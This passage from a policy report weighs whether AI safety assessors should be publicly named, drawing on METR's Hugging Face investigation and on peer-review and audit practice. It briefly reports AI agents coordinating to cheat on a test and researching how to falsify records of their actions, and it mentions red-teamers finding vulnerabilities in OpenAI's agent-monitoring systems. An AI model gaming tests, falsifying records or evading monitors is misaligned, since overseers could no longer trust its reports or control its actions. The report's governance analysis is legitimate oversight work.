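A developer with a veto over publication can block an unwelcome finding. After a report is published, people who dislike it can still put pressure on whoever wrote it. An assessing organisation faces most of this pressure once it is named. The table separates the pressure that comes from naming the organisation from the pressure added by naming individuals.

| Source of pressure | Typical threats | What the organisation's name already exposes | What individuals' names add |
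|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and the public | Harassment, attacks on motives | The organisation, its leaders and its funders | Ordinary staff and their families become targets |
| The developer | Lost access, lost contracts, lawsuits | Nearly everything, since the developer usually knows the team | Little, unless the developer never knew who wrote a passage |
| The profession | Lost job prospects, strained friendships | Close colleagues usually know who did the work | Rival developers and later employers find out too |
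| Hostile actors | Theft of confidential information, coercion | The organisation's computer systems | Whom to deceive or threaten, and what that person worked on |

### The dispute over METR's Hugging Face investigation

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August 2026, opens with the names of its three investigators. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August, and found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack. In early September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. Curi then reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Christiano. She added that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement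 that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

The answer on funding is accurate but doesn't address the family tie, which could sway someone OpenAI had never paid. METR had also disclosed in its report that it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed the credits to run its experiments and to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long.

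The answer on timing is more relevant, because it means that no investigator was assessing a company while married to a member of its controlling board. But Christiano and the foundation may already have been discussing the appointment in July or August, and the foundation didn't say in its announcement when those discussions began. If they had begun by then, there was a possible conflict of interest during the investigation.

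Nothing in the published reporting shows that the marriage changed a finding, and it is unclear whether any influence would have favored OpenAI. Christiano joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety throughout OpenAI. A committee member might want the company to look safe or might want its failures made public. The report was unflattering, since it described agents coordinating to cheat on a test and researching how to falsify the records of their actions.

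Readers could examine this possible conflict only because METR had named its investigators. METR promises to disclose any conflict that it can't remove, but a statement printed on 26 August could not have listed an appointment announced in September. An organisation could update its disclosures later, though outsiders would have to trust it to notice new conflicts and report them.

Anyone who knows METR's name could discover a different tie, without knowing which of its staff had gone to OpenAI. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and according to METR's *Updates*, METR began as a project there and became a separate nonprofit in late 2023.

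The marriage matters more for METR's next assessments at OpenAI than for the finished one. METR plans to examine the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, and those systems fall within the remit of Christiano's committee. If METR names the team doing this work, readers can see whether the same investigator is on it. METR could also announce that that investigator will not take part. Christiano, who also works as an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, has made a similar commitment there to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

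Publishing the names let readers ask these questions, but it also made an investigator's marriage national news. Axios reported the marriage without naming the investigator, which was enough for readers to understand the possible conflict. But METR's report had already narrowed the possibilities to three people, and others who took up the story had no obligation to withhold the name.

### Attacks on motives

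The story appeared during a political fight over AI safety. That week, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives also considered the existing assessors too close to the leading developers. An organisation that loses this argument could lose its place in any official system of AI assessment, whether or not it names its staff.

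*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, one of which was criticism of METR. All nine rose sharply after 8 September, when an Anthropic employee resigned with a widely read warning about AI. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing METR as an example of an embedded assessor, which Johnston thinks probably also contributed to the focus on METR.

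The investigators' names had been public for almost two weeks before the attacks surged. METR's new political importance therefore seems more likely to have triggered them than the names, although the names gave critics more material. Johnston searched for accounts promoting these criticisms, so his numbers don't show how common such views were. He also runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, and argues that industry figures were driving much of the campaign.

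The leaders of an assessment organization can be attacked even if its reports name nobody. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR's chief executive for supporting open borders, a view with no obvious bearing on METR's measurements. Publishing reports anonymously would not have prevented this, because the names of nonprofits' chief executives are public. But it could protect junior researchers from similar attacks.

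Questions about an assessor's beliefs are sometimes fair. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may be too quick to see danger in ambiguous evidence. But critics who accuse METR of both alarmism and closeness to AI companies are alleging biases that would push its findings in opposite directions. METR's published work is better evidence of whether it is biased than its staff's affiliations are. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low while criticising the company's arguments, which doesn't fit either accusation well.

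An organisation can also use its leaders to shield its staff. METR's president testified about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and METR published the text as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Senators could question a named person without the investigators having to appear.

Anonymity gives assessors little protection against political pressure that comes through their own employer, because their superiors know who they are. The US government's testing centre, called CAISI earlier in this report, has been given a longer name and is now CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the government moved someone off an assessment because of an inconvenient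 result, outsiders who had never known that the person was working on it would be less likely to notice.

### Losing the developer's cooperation

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that safety testing depends on developers choosing to cooperate. METR has given unusually direct evidence that this dependence affects what assessors write. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, it says its investigators were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. This awareness influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions, but readers can't tell how much blunter the report would otherwise have been.

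Leaving the investigators' names off would not have removed this pressure, because their concern was the future of outside investigations in general.

In this case, METR's criticism also led OpenAI to give it more access. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI. The company invited the investigators back after they questioned the data in their first private report, and again after they pointed out in their second that the data were incomplete. A developer that wants a credible report has a reason to answer such complaints, but a weaker one if it mainly wants to announce that an outside assessment took place.

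### Lawsuits and subpoenas against outside critics

The best-known legal cases involve critics who had no contract with the company they criticised. In July 2023 X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the company's social network, X. The company alleged that CCDH had broken the site's terms of service by collecting posts automatically and had improperly obtained other data, and it sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 federal judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X Corp. appealed.

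X sued organisations in that case, but in its suit against Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, it also named an employee, Eric Hananoki, as a defendant. Hananoki had written a November 2023 article reporting that advertisements on X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. A byline makes it easier to sue an author, because the company doesn't first have to find out who wrote the article. Even if the employer pays the legal costs, the author can spend years as a defendant.

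NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company while it was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk. One was the Future of Life Institute, which grades OpenAI in its safety index. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home to serve a subpoena demanding his private messages about California's SB 53. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a way to find out who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side.

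A subpoena can be costly even for a recipient who isn't accused of anything. A small nonprofit may have to hire lawyers and search years of messages. Johnston's Midas Project also received one, and he has said that insurers then refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

Governments can also pressure critics. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech. Again, the target was the organisation's public leader, not the staff who had collected the data.

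These critics differ from contracted assessors in ways that make their experience an uncertain guide:

- CCDH worked mostly from the outside, whereas a contracted assessor sees secrets under a non-disclosure agreement. A developer could sue such an assessor for breach of contract without having to argue about whether the criticism was fair.
- A developer can often redact a contracted assessor's report, block it or end the relationship. These measures are cheaper than a lawsuit and attract less attention, so the absence of lawsuits against assessors would not show that they were free to speak.
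- Developers use contracted assessors partly to reassure the public. Suing one would undermine that reassurance, while suing a hostile campaign group would not.
- Someone who personally signed a non-disclosure agreement can be sued under it even if the published report leaves out their name.

Publishing an individual's name therefore adds more legal risk for an independent critic like Hananoki than for a contracted assessor.

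### Friends, colleagues and future employers

People who assess frontier models often know the people who build them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR could not meet the independence standards for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

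Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that former employees of developers are well placed to judge what models can do. Both points are fair. A rule that excluded everyone with friends or former colleagues at a developer would leave few qualified assessors, and perhaps none for some tasks.

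Embedded assessment is likely to create more such ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a badge and a desk start to enjoy Friday night staff drinks. They then find it harder to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because documents alone are of little use.

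Naming assessors publicly does little to increase their temptation to go easy on friends at the developer, since those friends know who wrote the report anyway. It may even reduce the temptation slightly, because named assessors who go easy on a friend risk their reputations if readers later learn of the friendship.

Career pressure is different because rival developers also learn from a signed report who did the work. Whether that helps or harms an assessor probably depends on seniority. A well-known researcher can find work elsewhere, but someone in their first job may not want a harsh report to be the first thing an employer finds about them.

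### Theft and coercion

Assessors hold information that thieves want, including details of unreleased models and weaknesses in developers' defences. METR disclosed in August 2026 that it had had two notable security incidents that year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information either time.

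Attackers needed only METR's name to try this. An individual's name is more useful to attackers who want to trick that person into handing over a password, or to threaten or bribe them, as people did to reviewers after the OpenReview leak. METR already lists its staff on its website, so a signed report mainly reveals who worked on which project. An attacker could use that to work out which of 25 researchers is likely to have seen a particular company's secrets.

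Pressure on named assessors matters most while the secrets they know are still valuable. In October 2026 METR reported that two people, one from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's summary gives their employers but not their names. Naming them would help readers judge the test, but until OpenAI has fixed the vulnerabilities, it could also help an attacker find people who know how to evade the company's monitoring.

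### How often assessors come under pressure

Good figures on how often any of this happens to AI assessors do not seem to exist. At an October 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of chilled research would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). His comment suggests that advocates of protection did not have many examples.

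The shortage of examples is only weak evidence that pressure is rare. Non-disclosure agreements can hide disputes, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back has little reason to complain in public. When people decline the work because they fear the consequences, there is usually no record of it. The field is also too small for a few years without reported cases to prove much. Even if all 25 of METR's listed technical staff said that nobody had ever threatened them over their work, and they were typical of assessors generally, as many as about 11% of assessors could still have been threatened.

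The public cases probably give a distorted picture, because a softened sentence doesn't make news the way a lawsuit or an attack by a senior official does. METR's footnote about drafting decisions suggests that pressure to soften wording is real, but a single admission can't show how common it is. Assessing organisations could find out by asking their staff each year, in confidence, whether they had received threats, lost work or toned down a finding, and publishing the totals.

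### Safe harbours

Speakers at the 2024 workshop widely supported safe harbours for outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises, or is required by law, not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws responsibly. Red-teamers' work often looks like misuse, so they also need a technical safe harbour, under which the developer doesn't suspend their accounts for behaviour that would normally break its terms of use.

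Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have some of this protection. Geiger said the law should explicitly extend it to those who look for other problems with AI, such as bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Otherwise, someone who tricks a model into revealing a password might have more protection than someone who tricks it into giving racist advice.

A safe harbour of this kind would help an independent researcher who, like CCDH, is accused of breaking a website's terms by collecting data. It would not have stopped OpenAI's subpoenas, because OpenAI was not suing the nonprofits that received them. It also would not automatically protect a contracted assessor who published confidential findings without permission. To cover that case, the law or the contract would have to specify when a serious danger outweighs the duty of confidentiality, and who decides.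 A safe harbour can't make a developer invite an assessor back, and it does nothing about harassment by strangers.

### Anti-retaliation terms

Deb Raji, a researcher on AI audits, told the workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked developers for such protection, and the EU's code of practice includes a promise not to retaliate against some assessors who examine models after release.

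These promises are hard to enforce when a developer can punish an assessor simply by ending the working relationship. The developer can say that its priorities have changed or that it wanted different expertise, and it may be telling the truth. Contracts that removed some of the developer's discretion would protect assessors better. For example, a developer could commit to three assessments before seeing the results of the first, or agree to explain publicly why it ended an arrangement early. OpenAI's first embedded assessments are short pilots, one of them only six weeks long, so assessors may be writing their reports just as the company decides whom to keep.

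Anti-retaliation terms also don't address friendships between assessors and the staff of the company they assess. In auditing, an American rule partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to get a new audit partner after a set term. AI assessors could rotate their embedded staff in the same way, but a small organisation would soon run out of people and lose the knowledge that each team had built up.

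### Independent funding

METR relies mainly on donations and doesn't accept them from employees of frontier developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and the $400,000 in credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1% of that. OpenAI therefore had little financial leverage over METR, yet the investigators still worried about access, because donors can't supply a developer's unreleased models or internal records.

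Assessors disagree about whether to refuse payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in larger and better-established industries. Payment could support more assessors than donations can, and the field would then depend less on a few friendly donors. But a paid assessor has more to lose from a harsh report, unless someone other than the developer chooses the assessor or controls the money.

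A donor can also have an interest in the result. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, controls the company that builds the models and owns a significant stake in it. Readers would therefore want to know about a grant from the foundation, even though the money would not come directly from the company.

Donations also bring political risks. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, large American foundations with broad interests. They also include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which have links to effective altruism. Donations make METR less dependent on developers, but these links have given its political opponents another reason to question its motives. METR could avoid some of these attacks by hiding its donors, but readers could not then check its claim that no AI company pays it.

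## Arrangements between full naming and anonymity

Hiding an assessor's name from people who might harass them also hides it from readers who want to check for conflicts of interest. Some arrangements are meant to protect assessors while still allowing these checks, either by giving the names only to a certain group or by publishing them without saying who did what.

| Arrangement | Who can check competence and conflicts | Who can apply pressure | How someone could abuse it |
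|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals named | Anyone | Anyone, including strangers | An organisation lists prominent people who did little of the work |
| Lead named, team unnamed | Anyone can check the lead; only insiders can check the team | Strangers can target the lead | A respected figurehead signs for an inexperienced team |
| Organisation named, individuals known to a regulator | The regulator | Strangers can target the organisation; officials can target individuals | The regulator files the names without checking them |
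| Published pool, not linked to reports | Anyone can check the pool; only the organiser can check a particular panel | Strangers can target everyone in the pool | The organiser keeps picking the most lenient members |
| Naming by choice | Anyone can check those who sign | Strangers can target those who sign | Assessors sign only the reports that the developer likes |
| Naming after a delay | The organiser at first, anyone later | Strangers, but only later | The developer keeps extending the delay |

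Under all six arrangements the developer can usually apply pressure too, unless an intermediary keeps the names from it.

### Naming everyone, or only the lead

METR named all three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders could check the whole team for ties to OpenAI. Naming everyone works well when a few people share the judgement. A long list that doesn't explain who did what, like OpenAI's list of GPT-4's red-teamers, is less useful.

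British and American audit rules require firms to name the partner in charge but not the rest of the team. Naming only the lead of an AI safety assessment would usually identify the person with the most influence over its conclusions, while sparing junior staff publicity. But readers couldn't check whether unnamed team members have relatives at the developer, and they might overestimate the role of a lead who spent two days on an eleven-week project. The assessment report could help readers judge the lead's involvement by stating how long they worked on it and whether they saw the unredacted evidence.

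### Telling a regulator

British and EU law let an auditor's name stay secret in dangerous cases, provided that the authorities know it. Knowing a name is not the same as checking it, however. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has more detailed rules for checking the experts who review grant applications. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the official managing a review decides whether a reviewer has a conflict of interest. The rules count it as a conflict if, for example:

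- the reviewer, a close relative or a recent professional associate could gain financially from the application;
- any of them could receive more than $10,000 a year from the applicant in other ways;
- the reviewer works for the applicant or is negotiating for a job there.

"Recent" means they have worked together within the past three years. The rule on job negotiations would have covered the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist covered only current work. NIH's *Information for Reviewers* says reviewers must certify before and after each meeting that they have declared all their conflicts. The official still depends heavily on their honesty, because an undeclared tie may be impossible to spot.

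Giving names to a regulator also exposes assessors to pressure from officials, who would know whom to exclude from future work if they disliked a finding. A leak could expose everyone at once, as the OpenReview fault did. A professional body outside government could hold the names instead, but it would need to be independent enough of both developers and assessors to reject an unsuitable person.

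### Publishing a pool

NIH publishes the names of the scientists on its review panels but doesn't tell applicants which of them critiqued their proposal. At least three members write critiques of each application, and the applicant receives them. The panel then discusses the more promising applications, and every member without a conflict scores them, so applicants know roughly who voted. NIAID's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*, an older guide from NIH's infectious disease institute, says that reviewer assignments are confidential. NIH's current rules also forbid reviewers from disclosing their evaluations to outsiders.

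NIH says this confidentiality allows a candid exchange of opinions and protects trade secrets. Applicants may not contact panel members about an application before or after the review, and NIH can withdraw the application if they do. Publishing the roster before a meeting lets applicants object to a rival on the panel, but it also shows them whom to lobby, so the ban on contact is essential.

These rules seem likely to continue. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes replacing the overall scores that applicants see with three broad categories, but keeping the agency's other procedures for these panels. It proposes no change to the publication of names.

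Other funders make a similar distinction. *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review* found that 21 of 27 funders hid the names of external reviewers from applicants, but only four hid the names of everyone on the panel. Five of the 27 commented that they published a list of reviewers at the end of a funding round.

Many journals publish an annual list thanking everyone who reviewed for them, without saying which papers they read. NIAID posts a similar list each year, and its *Serving on a Peer Review Committee* presents this as a way to recognise reviewers' work. These lists credit reviewers and show what kind of expert an editor or funder relies on. But an author who suspects that a competitor rejected their paper can learn only that the competitor reviewed something that year.

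The European Commission publishes the names of the experts who evaluate proposals for the European Union's research programme as a pool, after their work is over. About 20,000 experts a year help with the EU's research schemes, and at least three assess each proposal, according to UKRO's *Evaluation of proposals* (2024). Under the previous programme, the Commission had a legal duty to publish the names at least once a year, according to WWU Centre for Europe's *List of Horizon 2020 expert evaluators published*. The Commission also published the names and scientific fields of the 2021 evaluators.

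The EU also limits how much any expert can depend on this work for income. Western Balkans Info Hub (2025) reports that experts can't normally earn more than €90,000 from the Commission over four years, and that at least a quarter of the experts appointed each year are newcomers. A similar cap on income from any one developer would make AI assessors less anxious about the next contract, but few organisations could find enough newcomers to meet a similar quota.

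Even a pool this large does not fully protect anonymity. FFG's *Expert Evaluators Participation at NCPs Info Events* warns that national advisers to EU applicants often know which experts evaluate particular fields. The field of frontier AI assessment is so small that making an informed guess would be even easier.

The closest precedent in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the board names its members publicly but doesn't disclose which five decide a standard case, to protect their safety. Staff assign members at random where possible, with at least one from the region most affected. The whole board can comment on the draft decision, and the published version includes any dissenting views. Meta funds the board through a trust at least six years in advance and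 can't take the money back.

Random assignment and irrevocable funding would both be valuable in AI assessment, because a developer couldn't choose a sympathetic panel or punish a harsh one by withholding its fee. But when decisions are unsigned, readers can't track an individual's record, and would not know if one board member always sided with Meta. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, complained that neither the majority opinion nor the dissent in one board decision was signed.

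The EU now has a public pool of AI experts too. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms. They can't work for an AI company in any way that could affect their independence. The European Commission (2025) told candidates they would have to declare relevant interests, including those of close family members, and that it would publish the declarations of the experts it chose. If the EU's AI Office asked a few of them to examine a model without naming them publicly, readers could check the whole panel for ties to the developer.

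Public declarations of ties to developers make the members of a secret panel easier to guess. If five members of a pool of 12 write a report, each member has a 42% chance of being one of the five. If four of the 12 have declared ties to the developer and must stand aside, the chance rises to 63% for each of the remaining eight. A pool protects its members well only if it is several times larger than the panel after these exclusions.

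### Leaving it to choice, or waiting

When assessors can choose whether to sign, the signed reports may be more favourable, as happened at Elsevier's pilot journals. An organiser could reduce this bias by making AI safety assessors decide whether to sign before they see any evidence. Some would still choose anonymity because they expected the developer to react badly to criticism, so the signed reports might still favour the least vindictive developers.

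Partial signing can also mislead readers. If 10 of a panel's 12 members sign, people may assume that the other two disagreed with the report, when they were only worried about their safety. The report should therefore give the number of unsigned members and say that they chose in advance not to sign.

Naming the assessors after the report is published suits temporary risks, such as those from an unfixed vulnerability or a secret launch date. When the names appear, readers can also see whether any assessor has since taken a job with the developer. But readers have to decide whether to trust the report before they can check who wrote it.

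Even a long delay doesn't remove the effects of publicity, as the Federal Reserve's transcripts showed. Any delay in naming AI assessors needs a fixed end date, and someone other than the developer should hold the names and publish them. Otherwise the developer could keep finding reasons to postpone publication.

### Filling a biological-risk panel

Suppose an organiser needs 12 experts to judge whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Thirty people are qualified, but ten have conflicts of interest. That leaves 20 to invite, so the organiser can fill the panel only if no more than eight of them (40%) refuse.

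The table applies the refusal rates from the *BMJ*'s trials to the 20 experts, assuming that they decide independently. In 1999, the refusal rate was 23% for anonymous review and 35% for signed review. In 2010 it was 55%, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of naming.

| Chance that each expert refuses | Average number who accept | Chance of filling all 12 places |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 15.4 | 98% |
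| 35% | 13 | 76% |
| 40% | 12 | 60% |
| 55% | 9 | 13% |

The 35% rate is below the limit, but the organiser would still fail about one time in four, because more people than expected may refuse by chance. To be about 96% sure of success, the organiser needs a refusal rate of 25% or less. The panel may also need particular skills. If only two of the 20 experts know how to grow a certain pathogen and the panel needs both, the chance that both agree is 42% at a 35% refusal rate.

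Naming assessors does not always determine whether enough experts accept. Suppose it deterred about one in six willing experts, as in the 1999 trial. It would then bring the average number of acceptances below 12 only if between about 29% and 40% of the experts would have refused anyway. Below that range, the organiser could name people and still get enough acceptances on average. Above it, the panel would probably fall short even with anonymity. In the survey of biomedical funders, 16 of 29 reported frequent problems with reviewers declining, although most funders hid external reviewers' names.

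The journal rates are a poor guide to what would happen in practice, for several reasons:

- Reviewing a paper takes a few hours, while testing a model can take weeks. More people may refuse because they lack the time.
- Reviewers in the 1999 trial risked annoying an author. Biological-risk experts may worry more about strangers who want their knowledge, and some employers may forbid them to take part.
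- An organiser can pay well, and some experts may see the work as a public duty. Both would reduce refusals.
- Experts in a small field talk to each other. If a respected colleague refuses, others may follow, which makes a badly short panel more likely than the table suggests.

An organiser who runs short of experts could accept some with conflicts of interest. NIH's director can waive a conflict if there is no other practical way to get the expertise and the conflict is unlikely to affect the integrity of the advice. Waivers for three of the ten excluded experts would raise the number of candidates to 23, so the organiser could tolerate 11 refusals, or 48%. Cutting the panel to ten people instead would raise the limit to 50%.

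Letting people with ties to one developer assess its competitors would be riskier. When organisations compete for an NIH contract, a reviewer with a conflict over one proposal generally can't judge the rival proposals either, unless the director grants a waiver because nobody else has the necessary expertise. Readers have more reason to scrutinise an assessor admitted under a waiver, so the report should describe the tie even if it withholds the name.

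### An audit, a red-team exercise and an investigation

Assessors who audit a developer's safety practices read policies, inspect records and interview staff. Their conclusions depend on judgement, and they seldom need knowledge that would interest a terrorist, so there is little reason to hide all their names from the public. The best arrangement is probably to name the organisation and the lead assessor, and to have an outside body check the rest of the team for conflicts of interest. If the lead faces a credible threat of violence, the organisation could withhold the name and disclose that it has done so, as British law requires when a company auditor's name is withheld.

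A red-team exercise involving dangerous biological knowledge calls for more secrecy, because a list of participants would show hostile actors whom to approach for ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing only the pool of eligible experts wouldn't protect participants much in the example above, because each of the 20 experts would have a 60% chance of being on the panel. Delaying publication of the names also helps less than it would with a software flaw, since a method of making a pathogen more dangerous still works after the developer updates its model.

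The report should name the assessing organisation, while a regulator or another independent body holds the individual assessors' names. Many of the assessors already publish under their own names, so only their participation and findings need to stay confidential. The public would have no way of knowing if a panel member later joined the developer, so the independent body should repeat its conflict-of-interest check about a year after the assessment and publish the result.

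The case for naming individuals is strongest in incident investigations. A few people decide what happened and who was responsible, often from incomplete evidence, and a conflict of interest may come to light only after they finish. Those who reached the conclusions should normally sign the report when it comes out, but technicians who only retrieved files could stay unnamed. If the investigators know about weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed, the publisher could withhold their names for a set period, such as 90 days.

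Investigators should also keep their declarations up to date. The EU requires its AI panel members to revise theirs whenever a change of circumstances requires it. Under a similar rule, METR would have had to update its August report once Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### What to publish instead of names

A developer can easily make an anonymous panel sound more impressive than it was. Staufer and colleagues' template, described earlier, covers assessors' backgrounds in aggregate, but readers also need to know how the organiser chose and paid them. For the imaginary biological-risk panel, the difference between vague and useful disclosure might look like this:

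| Subject | Too vague | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Leading experts took part | Seven virologists, three bacteriologists and two toxin specialists, all with at least ten years of laboratory work |
| Selection | The panel was independent | A university chose the panel. It excluded ten of 30 qualified people for conflicts, and eight declined |
| Payment | Members received compensation | The developer paid the university in advance, and the university paid each member the same fixed fee |
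| Conflicts | No member had a conflict | In the past three years no member or close relative had worked for a frontier developer, taken its money or discussed a job there |
| Dissent | The panel judged the risk low | Nine members judged the risk low and three judged it moderate; the report includes the three members' reasons |
| Verification | All details were checked | A named official at the university checked members' identities, careers and declarations |

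Verification matters most, because readers can't confirm the other details themselves. The verifier should have no tie to the developer and should sign the statement by name. They should also say what they checked, since confirming that someone has a doctorate is much easier than ruling out an undisclosed payment.

The number of experts who declined to take part is worth publishing, along with any reasons they gave. If most of them objected to the confidentiality terms, the panel may have lost its most independent members. Dissenters' reasons are also more useful than an average score, though an editor may need to remove phrases that would identify the writer.

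Too much detail about unnamed assessors can identify them. Only one person might fit the description "a former vaccine researcher who advised OpenAI in 2025". *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* reports a similar worry among applicants for a New Zealand grant, some of whom doubted that removing their names would hide their identities in such a small research community. The organiser can reduce this risk by listing the panel's qualifications and its conflicts of interest separately, so that readers can't match one to the other.

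Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to report a conflict of interest that the organiser missed, because they don't know who the assessors are. Colleagues who know that someone is on a panel may still spot a problem, so the report should list a confidential contact outside the developer. NIH's *Our Continued Commitment to Integrity and Fairness in Peer Review* (2026) directs applicants, reviewers and other researchers to channels for raising such concerns.
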